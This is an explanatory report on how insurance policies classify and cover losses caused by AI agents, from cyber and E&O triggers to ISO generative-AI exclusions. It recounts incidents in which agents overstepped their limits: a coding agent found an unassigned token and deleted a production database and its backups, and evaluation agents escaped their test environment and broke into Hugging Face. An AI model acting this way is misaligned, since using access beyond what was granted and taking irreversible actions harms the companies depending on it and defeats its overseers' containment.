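# How insurers classify losses from AI agents, and what that rewards

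## How a loss caused by an AI agent reaches an insurance policy

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out through tools or accounts, with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to write and run code, deal with customers, place orders and move money. Agents have wiped databases, and they can misdirect a payment or break into another company's systems. A company that suffers a loss caused by an agent, or is sued over one, usually turns to the insurance it already holds. Insurers wrote most of the wording in those policies with human mistakes and human attackers in mind.

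An agent matters to an insurer because it changes things outside itself. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates information risk, which comes from the information a system gives people, from action risk, which comes from what the system does. A model that drafts text for an employee to check carries mostly information risk. If the same model is connected to a payment system, it can cause an insured loss by itself.

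Several companies are usually involved in one AI agent. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. An agent developer, such as the coding-agent company Cursor, builds a product on that model and sells it. An operator uses the agent and gives it permissions. The operator might be a bank that runs an agent on its own accounts or a two-person start-up that lets one edit its code. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a model provider sells its own agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of business deployments.

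### The parts of a policy

The insuring clause of a commercial insurance policy can contain most of the policy's standard parts in one sentence. In Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), a specimen form, the insurer agrees to pay up to a limit, for loss above a retention, if the loss results from "a data breach, security failure, or extortion threat". The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the retention is the part of each loss that the insured company pays itself. The named events are the trigger, and without one the insurer owes nothing, however large the loss. The Hiscox form also requires that the event first occur on or after an agreed date and that the company discover it during the policy period.

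Exclusions then remove particular kinds of loss from cover. An endorsement is an added form that changes the standard text to widen or narrow cover. Some insurers now use endorsements to exclude AI losses, while others use them to confirm that they will pay such losses. A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might collect only $500,000 on an AI claim. If that company had a $100,000 retention and a $2 million AI loss, its insurers would pay $1.9 million without the sublimit but only $500,000 with it, leaving the company to bear the remaining $1.5 million.

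Policies also differ in whose loss they pay for. First-party cover pays for harm to the insured company's own systems, data and income. Liability cover pays what the company owes to somebody else, and usually the cost of defending the claim. The Hiscox form offers both, covering the company's own data recovery and business interruption costs as well as damages and claim expenses arising from other people's losses. Travelers' *CyberRisk Tech Coverage* (2020) divides its liability cover into insuring agreements for privacy and security, for media, and for technology errors and omissions, each with its own trigger. Only the agreements with a limit on the buyer's declarations page apply, so two companies with the same Travelers form can have quite different insurance.

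### What each kind of policy pays for

General liability insurance pays when a business's operations injure someone or damage their property, and for some other wrongs such as injurious advertising. It is unlikely to cover deleted data. The standard US form defines property damage as physical injury to tangible property, or loss of its use, and the definition reproduced in Insurance Practice's *Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability* (2015) adds that "electronic data is not tangible property". PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015) explains that the form also excludes damages that arise from lost, corrupted or inaccessible data. This exclusion seems to block claims that the definition alone might allow, such as a customer's claim for loss of use of machines that sit idle because data is missing. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts much of the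 standard wording in the US market, sells a separate form for companies that want to restore some of this cover.

Product liability insurance pays when something a company made or sold injures a person or damages property. In the US, it is commonly part of the general liability policy. It suits physical harm caused by a warehouse robot or an AI-run heating system, but Zhu considers it a bad fit for purely financial loss from a faulty digital output.

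Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), pays for a client's loss from mistakes or negligence in the insured's services. Technology E&O covers companies that sell software and technology services. Coverage doesn't require an injury or a hack, so it is the natural policy for many losses caused by AI agents.

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as data breaches, ransomware and network outages, including the costs of investigation, restoration and lost business. Many policies also cover liability to people whose data was leaked. The events that trigger coverage vary widely between policies, and the meaning of terms like "security failure" and "unauthorized access" depends on the policy.

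Directors' and officers' liability insurance (D&O) pays for claims that a company's leaders managed it badly, breached their duties or misled investors. It does not pay to restore a database, but it could apply if shareholders later sue the board for giving agents access to critical systems without oversight.

### One deletion, described three ways

As a running example, suppose a software company, the operator, runs the booking system for a group of hotels. It buys a coding agent from an agent developer, which built the agent on a model provider's model, and gives the agent valid credentials for the live database. An engineer asks the agent to repair a failing data import. The agent finds that old records conflict with new ones, deletes the hotel group's tables to clear the conflict, and completes the import. Nobody has broken in or asked for a deletion. The hotels lose weeks of reservations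 and demand compensation. The operator also has to pay engineers to rebuild the data.

Someone who calls this *operator error* will point out that the operator gave an agent write access to live data for a job it could have tried on a copy, required no human approval before a deletion, and kept no separate backup. On this description, a badly run service harmed the hotels, and the operator would look to its technology E&O policy to cover their claim. Zhu expects companies that use agents to face claims like this over deployment decisions and failures of supervision. The cost of rebuilding the data is the operator's own loss, so it needs first-party cover, probably in a cyber policy, with a trigger broad enough to include an accident.

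Describing the loss as a *product defect* shifts attention to the companies that made the agent. Perhaps the developer sold a coding agent that could issue an irreversible command without stopping for confirmation, or advertised a safeguard that failed. The relevant insurance is then the developer's, and possibly the model provider's if the fault lies in the model. Even though the alleged fault is a product defect, the developer would turn to its technology E&O cover rather than a product liability policy, because the hotels lost data and revenue but suffered no physical damage. Product liability would be the obvious policy if a similar defect had let an agent shut off the heating and burst the hotels' pipes.

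If the credentials suited the task and the agent had passed sensible tests, but it still chose deletion from among several ways to finish, the loss falls under *autonomous action*: a loss attributed to the agent's own choice within the access it was given, with no attacker and no plain human mistake. Many companies would claim on their cyber policy. But cyber wording assumes an intruder, Salangsang argues, so a company whose own agent deletes records with valid credentials may have no trigger for coverage. The law firm Morgan Lewis takes a similar view in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), saying that an expensive decision by a system working as designed may look more like an operational or professional liability loss than a cyber event.

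Coverage depends heavily on what the agent's action leads to. Morgan Lewis also describes a security agent that has permission to find and repair weaknesses. The agent exploits one, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved there either, but the result is a data breach, which is a recognised event under cyber policies. In the booking example no data leaked, so the operator would have to show that a deletion by its own software counts as a security failure or a network interruption under its particular policy. A policy written around AI behaviour, such as the standalone product that the insurance firm Armilla offers with backing from Lloyd's, doesn't require a breach and would fit the booking example more easily.

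An AI agent cannot be held legally liable, even if it is called autonomous. Li states in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons and that their owners are responsible for what they do. According to Zhu, the division of liability among developers, operators and others is unsettled in many jurisdictions. The hotels would still sue a company, most likely the operator they have a contract with. The operator's E&O insurer might then object that nobody was negligent, and the dispute would again depend on whether someone should have foreseen the deletion. Calling the agent autonomous can therefore weaken a claim under both of the policies that an operator is most likely to hold.

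### A real deletion

The example resembles a case that drew wide attention in April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the production database and its backups, which Railway hosted, in nine seconds. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars.

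All three labels fit this loss. Crane blamed two products: Cursor, whose guardrails had not stopped the agent, and Railway, whose interface carried out the deletion with no confirmation step. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the token had the widest access Railway offers, although a narrower one would have done the job, which sounds like operator error. He also conceded two product faults. Railway's token screen did not make the right choice obvious, and its programming interface deleted data at once, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. He added that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step".

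Crane said Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so each one in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab listed several narrower types, the narrowest limited to a single project. If Crane is right, a careful operator could not have limited the agent's access, and the loss looks like the result of a defect in the host's product. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS missed a safer option, partly because of a confusing screen. An insurer would have to settle this disagreement before classifying the loss, and proving what caused an agent's loss is often harder than it was here.

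PocketOS also differs from the booking example in ways that could change the insurance outcome. Its agent found a credential that no one had given it, so a policyholder could argue that the access was unauthorised, which might bring the loss back within a cyber trigger. Railway eventually recovered the data, so the lasting damage was smaller than it first appeared, but the rental companies had already spent a working day reconstructing their bookings. The agent's access matches the booking example more closely in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, where the agent reportedly had access to the production server from the start.

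It is hard to say how often this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells security software for AI and benefits if the problem looks large. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, reported in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it is weak evidence about agents.

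### Triggers, exclusions and the missing codes

A claims handler asks whether an event meets a policy's trigger and whether an exclusion removes it from cover. Operator error, product defect and autonomous action are useful categories for asking who should have prevented a loss, but claims handlers don't sort losses into them. Chubb, one of the large commercial insurers, has told brokers that AI-driven events "will not arrive labelled as 'AI claims'" and will look like cyber breaches, fraud losses, negligence claims or actions against directors. Li sorts hypothetical losses in the same way, regardless of whether the operator, the developer or the agent was at fault. An agent that leaks its credentials produces a cyber loss, and an agent that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person produces an errors and omissions (E&O) loss.

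This habit makes it harder to learn from the claims. In June 2026, Zhu was still calling for AI-specific cause-of-loss codes, which insurers would attach to each claim when it arrives. The proposed categories include operational failures, autonomous decision errors, model-performance failures, outages at a supplier, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Zhu argues that if insurers file early claims under generic cyber or E&O headings, they will lose the evidence they need to set prices later. Trout and colleagues also want a standard way to classify incidents, but their list of common agent failures uses different categories, namely failures of reliability, alignment, security and interaction between agents. The booking deletion would probably be an autonomous decision error on Zhu's list, while on theirs it could be a failure of reliability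 or alignment, depending on why the agent did it. Both schemes are researchers' proposals, and there is no sign yet of a shared industry code for agent losses.

### How insurance changes the motive to take care

Most cover for agents today is *silent cover*, which exists only because a policy does not mention AI. If the software company's E&O policy insures mistakes in its services and does not mention AI, it may cover the hotels' claim even though the insurer never priced the risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. The estimate must be rough, since they also report that many insurers have no data on their AI exposure. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for agents and stands to gain if insurers start asking about them.

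*Moral hazard* is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. An operator with generous cover may skip an approval step that slows its engineers down. Insurers use retentions partly to counter this, by making the company that could have prevented the loss pay part of every loss itself.

*Adverse selection* concerns who buys the insurance. If an insurer cannot tell careful operators from careless ones, it has to charge them all a similar price. The careful ones decide they are overpaying and drop out, leaving the insurer with the worse risks, so it has to raise the price.

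*Subrogation* is the insurer's right to recover what it has paid from whoever caused the loss. The operator's insurer might compensate the hotels and then pursue the agent developer for the money. Classifying the loss as a product defect gives the insurer someone to pursue, whereas classifying it as operator error alone leaves the cost with the operator and its insurer.

The right is worth little against a company that cannot pay. A company is *judgment-proof* when it owes more than it has, and small agent developers could easily end up in that position. Suppose a developer has $3 million in assets and no insurance. It loses $3 million whether a court orders it to pay $5 million or $50 million, so the threat of the larger judgment gives it no extra reason to test its agent.

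## The case for keeping agent losses in cyber and professional policies

Many cyber insurers believe that companies can insure their AI agents with the policies they already buy. If an agent leaks data or takes a system down, the cyber policy should pay, because it covers leaks and outages. If an agent's mistake harms a client, the professional liability (E&O) policy should cover the client's claim. The insurer may add a few words to confirm that using AI doesn't change the coverage, but the company doesn't need a standalone AI policy.

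### AI as a "risk amplifier"

"AI is treated as a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk," said Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. An attacker may use AI to find a software flaw much faster, but the victim still suffers a data breach. QBE therefore keeps losses in its cyber policy whenever an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Rebiah Bardot-Girard of AXA XL, who similarly says that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in areas such as identity management and supplier oversight. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum wrote for the analytics firm CyberCube, argues that AI risk as a whole extends far beyond cyber, but it still places AI-assisted attacks within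 existing cyber and crime insurance.

Customers seem to want this. A spokesperson for Beazley told Reuters that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters see that it is important to offer a product that covers such events. A cyber policy already pays for investigators, data recovery and lost business, and a company needs that help after a deletion no matter who or what caused it. Many companies would never shop for a specialist AI product. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that, for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

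Broad cover can also make it less important to establish the cause of a loss. A typical cyber policy covers human error (Phillips 2026, in *Viewpoint*), but an insurer with a broad AI exclusion could contest a claim for such an error because someone had used an AI tool. In the booking example, the operator's loose permissions and the agent's choice both contributed to the deletion. An insurer that covers both kinds of accident can pay to rebuild the data without first deciding how much each contributed, as it would have to if it covered human mistakes but excluded AI.

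*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) supports the same position for liability claims. It argues that several existing forms of liability insurance already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. But Abraham and Sharkey also expect insurance that expressly covers AI losses to grow, as cyber insurance once did. The law firm Fenwick says insurers handled AI mostly through cyber and technology E&O policies until recently, but thinks this arrangement is quickly ending.

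Most of the people who defend keeping agent losses in these policies work for companies that sell or arrange cyber insurance. Phillips, for example, runs cyber portfolio underwriting at the insurer Coalition. Munich Re valued the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects about $28 billion by 2030, so insurers have a lot of business to protect. The market is also highly competitive. In Resilience's *The AI governance gap*, the cyber insurer's chief underwriting officer writes that prices have favoured buyers for several years and that some insurers ask fewer questions to win customers. An insurer that told its customers to look elsewhere for AI cover might lose them. Insurers may therefore offer reassurance about AI partly because of competition, as well as because of how they assess the risk.

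### The cyber triggers and the booking deletion

The amplifier argument works well when AI leads to an event that the policy already names. The outcome is less clear when an operator's own agent causes the damage. Morgan Lewis lists four terms on which cyber cover often depends: security failure, unauthorised access, privacy event and network interruption. The booking company would have trouble meeting the common definitions of these terms, because its agent deleted the hotels' tables with valid credentials.

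A *security failure* usually means that the company's protections failed to stop something like an intrusion or malicious code. The definition normally depends on what got past the protections, which in this case was a user with valid credentials. It may not be enough, then, for the booking company to argue that it lacked a basic protection because no one had to approve a deletion.

*Unauthorised access* gives the company a better argument, because permission can mean permission to enter a system or permission to do a particular thing in it. The engineer asked for a repair to a data import, and nobody asked for a deletion, so the agent arguably went beyond its authority. The insurer would reply that the operator gave the agent permissions that allowed deletion, and that the engineer left the method to the agent. Insurers have met this problem with people, such as a payroll clerk who uses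 a legitimate login to pay a friend. The clerk is allowed to enter the system but not to make the payment. The booking company could claim that its agent did something similar if the policy covers use beyond a person's authority, but the claim probably fails if the policy covers only entry without permission.

A *privacy event* usually requires someone to expose or steal personal information, and no one exposed or stole the hotels' records. Europe may be an exception, because the General Data Protection Regulation counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. A policy that defines privacy events by reference to privacy law might then pay some of the costs, even though the company's main problem is that it no longer has the data.

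The last of the four, *network interruption*, is the most promising. Some policies pay only if a security failure caused the interruption, so the company would face the first problem again. Others also cover unplanned system failures, including those caused by human error. Even then, the insurer could deny that the system had failed, since the servers kept running, and the company would have to argue that a booking system without bookings isn't working. If the company won, it could recover lost income and perhaps the cost of restoration, but it would still need liability cover for the hotels' claim.

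*Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) shows how much cover can depend on how a loss is described. The paper compares seven types of policy with 15 categories of AI risk and rates cyber insurance the strongest available cover. It finds that cyber and technology E&O policies typically provide strong cover for system errors that destroy data. But it lists autonomous AI actions among the largest gaps, because insurers rarely cover them without a clear link to a security failure. Its example of an autonomous action is a 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed a customer's database, which was also a system error that destroyed data. The booking deletion fits both categories too, so the paper gives reasons both for and against expecting cover.

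Defenders of existing policies can reply that cyber cover was never meant to cover every loss from an agent. The hotels' claim would go to the operator's technology E&O policy. But if the hotel group had run the agent itself and deleted its own reservations, no client would have a claim against it, and cover for the whole loss would depend on the cyber triggers. Laux and colleagues warn more generally that a company whose AI harms only the company itself may have no first-party cover. Existing policies therefore protect an operator better against its customers' losses than against its own.

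### When an agent is "acting as designed"

If an agent is working as designed and makes an expensive decision, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event, according to Claims Journal. Some executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions, and liability in these cases is one focus.

A cyber insurer has an understandable reason to want this limit. Suppose a hotel's purchasing agent buys three years' supply of linen because it expects prices to rise, and prices fall. The hotel's systems worked and its data is safe. If an employee had made the same purchase, nobody would expect a cyber policy to cover the loss. An insurer that paid because software made the purchase would be insuring the hotel's business judgment at a premium based on the risk of hacking and outages.

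The phrase "as designed" is much harder to apply to the booking deletion. The developer designed its agent to choose its own steps and run database commands, and the agent did both, but nobody designed it to erase a client's reservations. If the phrase refers to how the agent works, it could exclude almost every mistake by a functioning agent from cyber cover, but if it refers to the results the developer wanted, it would exclude very little. An insurer can't easily settle the question by checking the design, because model providers train their models instead of writing a rule for each situation.

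Morgan Lewis suggests that policies may need to separate the technology from the resulting harm, which seems a better way to draw the line. The deletion damaged data, which cyber insurance exists to restore, while the linen purchase only cost money. A policy that distinguished between these harms could cover the deletion and exclude the purchase without anyone having to establish what the developer intended. But it would need a trigger for accidental damage to data by authorised software, which many cyber policies don't clearly have.

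A loss that isn't classified as cyber may still be insured, perhaps under professional liability or crime cover. But the professional liability insurer may deny that anyone was negligent, so Salangsang advises companies to ask before renewal which losses each insurer would say the other should pay. A company could reduce the problem by buying cyber and professional cover as a package from one insurer, although a loss would still have to meet the trigger for one of them.

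### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claims Journal said in late August that no damage had been reported. The incident is still a useful test case because one company was the victim and another had developed and run the agents. The analysis below is based on common policy wording and doesn't describe an actual claim by either company.

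Hugging Face had given the agents no permission to enter, so the break-in looks like both a security failure and unauthorised access. Its cyber policy could pay for an investigation and for any restoration or notification, above the retention. The amplifier view is most convincing here, because the victim needs the same help whether the intruder was a person or a program.

The policy's wording could still cause trouble. If it covers access by an unauthorised "person", the insurer might object that an AI agent isn't one. Hugging Face could answer that the agents were OpenAI's tools and that a company is a legal person. But if the policy also requires a malicious act, this answer raises another problem, because OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face. Laux and colleagues note that many cyber definitions rely on a line between malicious and accidental acts that AI blurs, and that a breach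 is equally real whether someone ordered it or the agent had poor guardrails. Wording that depends only on whether the victim had given permission would avoid both problems.

OpenAI's liability insurer would start from a different position because OpenAI was running the agents. The insurer could treat them as insiders, like employees who exceed their instructions. Liability policies often protect a company against claims over a rogue employee while excluding deliberate wrongdoing by its leaders. The comparison helps OpenAI, but an AI agent is not an employee under ordinary definitions, and the insurer could reject the comparison.

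The insurer is more likely to see the agents as OpenAI's tools and the break-in as OpenAI's failure to contain them. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance would then fit poorly, because it usually covers mistakes in products or services supplied to others, and this was an internal test. The network security part of a cyber policy may fit better, because it often covers claims that arise when a problem in the insured's systems spreads to someone else's. The insurer might reply that a company testing agents on cybersecurity tasks should have expected the danger. California makes a similar allegation in its suit against OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026.

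An agent can be an outsider under one policy and a tool under another, because each policy describes events from the position of the company it insures. But this affects what insurers learn. Laux and colleagues classify the break-in by what went wrong with the AI, so they file it under "Automated Decision Failure", in the same group as an Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a refund that didn't exist. Hugging Face's insurer would probably record a hacking loss, and its claims data might then show nothing about how OpenAI had contained its agents.

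### What the new wording changes

Cyber insurers have begun to write the amplifier view into their policies. In March 2024, Coalition introduced an endorsement that covers AI-related failures of computer security and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. Kenneally reports that Hiscox and QBE added cover for several emerging AI risks in 2025. By July 2026, CFC had put explicit AI wording into its cyber, professional liability and technology E&O policies, according to Insurance Business. Resilience is defining terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data poisoning attack" (an attack that corrupts the data an AI system learns from).

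According to Salangsang, the cyber endorsements usually confirm that a security failure still counts as one when AI causes it, and that cover for fraudulent transfers can apply when a criminal uses a deepfake to give the instructions. This should prevent an insurer from refusing a claim merely because AI was involved. It would help Hugging Face if its insurer objected that the intruder wasn't human. It helps the booking company much less, because the company first has to show that it had a security failure.

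It is also unclear how many insurers have adopted such wording. A Reuters report in Claims Journal says insurers are mostly clarifying their policies and adding few exclusions. But *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes research by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the think tank RAND in which the largest group of insurers says nothing about AI. Reuters relied on analysts and eight executives at major companies and wrote mainly about cyber, while the RAND researchers read insurers' filings across many kinds of insurance and identified the silent group by elimination. They concluded that silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

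CyberCube also leaves insurers to decide which policies cover AI events. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid in CyberCube's report that sets six families of AI events against eleven types of policy. Each insurer is supposed to mark the 66 squares as covered, excluded, or silent and unclear. CyberCube left them all blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording and appetite for risk.

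Professional liability insurance is changing less favourably for buyers. Research by the broker Willis, cited by Insurance Business, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 these insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either expressly covering it or excluding it absolutely. Keeping agent losses in existing policies relies on E&O insurance to cover the claims that cyber insurance misses. If the booking company's E&O policy excluded AI, the company would have to pay the hotels itself, even if its cyber insurer had issued a generous endorsement.

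### Ordinary security controls and agent errors

The main objection to this approach is that it may reward precautions that do not prevent agent losses. Cyber insurers have usually asked about controls such as multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity at login), prompt fixes for known software flaws, and software that detects malicious activity on the company's machines. The booking company could have had all of these working properly when its agent deleted the tables. If these controls determine its premium, the company saves money by improving its logins but may save nothing by requiring approval for deletions.

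Erin Kenneally says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that no standard cyber control would have helped in about 92% of AI incidents. The figure comes from a paper on Kenneally's own Substack. Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, using sources such as the AI Incident Database, and judged that in 329 of them no standard control in place beforehand could plausibly have interrupted or materially reduced the harm. Existing controls would have partly helped in the other 28, but would not have fully prevented any of them.

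Kenneally is chief executive of DLTASKOP, which aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, and so benefits if they decide that their usual questions are inadequate. Kenneally also coded the incidents personally. The earlier *Artificial Insurance* compared 11 common controls with 15 AI threats and found a similar result, an average gap of about 78%, but it is not independent confirmation because it has the same author and also relies on expert judgment.

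A bigger difficulty is that the 357 incidents are not a sample of agent losses, or even of losses that a business might insure. RAND researchers examined 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. We wouldn't expect better patching to stop a stranger from publishing a fake video. If Kenneally's incidents had the same mix, about 300 would be of this kind and 57 would not. The 28 cases in which controls helped could all be among those 57, a success rate of nearly half, or they could all be deepfake frauds, in which case controls helped with none of the 57. The 92% figure is consistent with both possibilities, so we can infer little from it about agents that delete data or misdirect payments.

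A different 92% figure appears to support the opposite view. IBM (2026) found that, among organisations reporting a breach of their AI models or applications, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Roughly one in five organisations in IBM's research reported such a breach, which would be about 120 of the 602 companies that Joos (2026) gives as the sample. This suggests that access controls deserve attention, but it doesn't show how many breaches they would have prevented without also knowing how many companies without a breach lacked them. IBM's figure is also about attacks on AI systems, whereas nobody attacked the booking company's agent.

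The objection is still reasonable without the number. As Kenneally says, the usual controls can't establish whether an authorised decision by an AI system is appropriate. But some familiar precautions would have helped the booking company. Limits on what each account can do might have stopped the deletion, and a separate backup would have made it much cheaper. Cyber insurers already have reason to ask about both precautions, because these also limit the damage from ransomware.

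Insurers could keep agent losses in cyber policies and change the questions they ask companies. Kenneally recommends that they require human oversight of critical AI actions and tighter access controls. Resilience already asks whether people check AI outputs or the systems run without review. Verifying the answers is harder. Laux and colleagues point out that an insurer scanning a company from outside may learn that it uses Claude, but can't easily tell what for. They add that questionnaire answers soon go out of date. The booking company could truthfully say in January that an engineer reviews every change, then give an agent write access to the live database by March.

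## The case for excluding AI losses

Some insurers would rather exclude AI losses from their policies until they know what those losses cost. An exclusion lets an insurer keep selling ordinary liability cover to a hotel or a builder without taking on a risk that the premium doesn't cover. Joe Lam of Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), helped write the best-known AI exclusions. He told Carrier Management that without exclusions, insurers "might just walk away from the risk".

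### Why insurers say they can't price AI

An insurer normally sets a premium by estimating how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. For AI agents, it has little evidence for either estimate. Suppose an insurer covers 300 operators for a year and receives no claims. By a common statistical rule, the true rate of claims could still be as high as 1% a year. If the average claim would cost $2 million, the fair premium before expenses could be anywhere from close to nothing to $20,000 per operator. Other insurers are more worried about how little they can see of the technology. "It's too much of a black box," said Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic, in PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Mosaic covers some AI-enhanced software but has declined to cover large language models.

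The technology also changes faster than claims come in. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a one-year policy and 64-fold over the two years an insurer might spend collecting and settling claims. Longer tasks aren't necessarily riskier, but an agent that works alone all day has more chances to access the wrong database. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers should price agents partly from performance tests, since claims data will always lag behind. An insurer that doesn't trust those tests may prefer an exclusion.

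Accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured companies at once, is a problem even for an insurer that knows the average loss. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it will pay for about ten a year and rarely for more than 20. If they all depend on the same flaw, it will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, yet only a very large insurer could survive the second. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. An insurer could address part of this problem by excluding only losses caused by failures of the underlying model.

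Insurers also had a bad experience with *silent cyber*. Older property and liability policies did not mention hacking, so companies claimed on them for cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware struck in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, and in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a war exclusion did not excuse them from paying. Insurers eventually excluded cyber losses from their standard policies and sold separate cover for them. Lyons thinks they are doing the same with AI, only faster. This history is a good reason for policies to address AI explicitly, but an insurer can also do that by covering AI losses and charging for the cover.

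Lawsuits over AI are increasing, but insurers can learn very little from them about agents that damage things. Carrier Management cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in cases between 2021 and 2025. The study used data from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Patents, copyright and privacy together made up a third of the cases, and Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, said that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities.

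### The three ISO forms

ISO's three exclusions for general liability took effect in January 2026. They are optional endorsements, so each insurer decides whether to add one to a policy. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording of each exclusion.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
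| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes wrongs such as libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. An insurer that worries about defamatory chatbots but not physical accidents could therefore choose CG 40 48. CG 35 08 is for businesses, such as robot manufacturers, that insure their products and finished work under a separate coverage part.

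General liability insurance was already unlikely to pay for a wiped database or a misdirected payment, so the exclusion forms make little difference to the losses agents are best known for. But if a company's agent turned off a hotel's heating and the pipes burst, CG 40 47 could remove cover the company probably had the year before.

Insurers' supporters say the forms only clarify an existing intention. PropertyCasualty360 says the general liability policy did not contemplate this exposure, but also says that adding a form will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded AI before. A company whose policy has no AI exclusion could use the second statement to argue that its insurer must pay.

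### A chatbot and an agent under one definition

All three ISO forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk took the definition from government sources and the national association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, a trade association for insurance agents.

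The ISO definition depends on what a system can produce, regardless of what it was doing when the loss happened. An AI agent built on a language model clearly meets it, since even an instruction to delete a table is code. The forms therefore treat two very different accidents alike. In one, a restaurant prints an allergy notice drafted by a chatbot, and a diner falls ill. In the other, an agent running a warehouse sends a forklift into a worker. The restaurant's staff could have read the notice before anyone relied on it, while nobody may have had time to stop the forklift. An insurer might reasonably want to cover the restaurant and exclude the warehouse, but it can't do so using the ISO definition.

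The definition applies less clearly to older kinds of AI. Lyons's vision system learned from data, but it only accepts or rejects parts. An insurer could call each decision a "response", and the manufacturer could answer that generative AI means systems that make something new. If the manufacturer is right, the form doesn't exclude the accident Lyons uses to explain why insurers are worried.

Some insurers write their own definitions. The law blog Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton's definition includes systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts. It lists ChatGPT and Bard among its examples, though Google dropped the name Bard in 2024. A company could argue that an agent acting on a schedule falls outside this definition because it isn't responding to a user's prompt. Other insurers' definitions now mention autonomous agents, according to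 the filing-data company Insuraviews, whose findings appear in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

The ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. US courts often read this phrase broadly. New York courts, for example, ask whether the injury would have happened without the excluded thing, which doesn't have to be the main cause.

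Suppose an agent controls a hotel's heating and turns it off on a freezing night to save money. A pipe that a plumber should have replaced bursts, the night porter ignores an alarm, and a ceiling falls on a guest. The porter and the plumber share the blame, but the guest would not have been hurt if the agent had left the heating on. Under the New York test, the hotel could lose cover for the entire claim, including the part that was the porter's fault.

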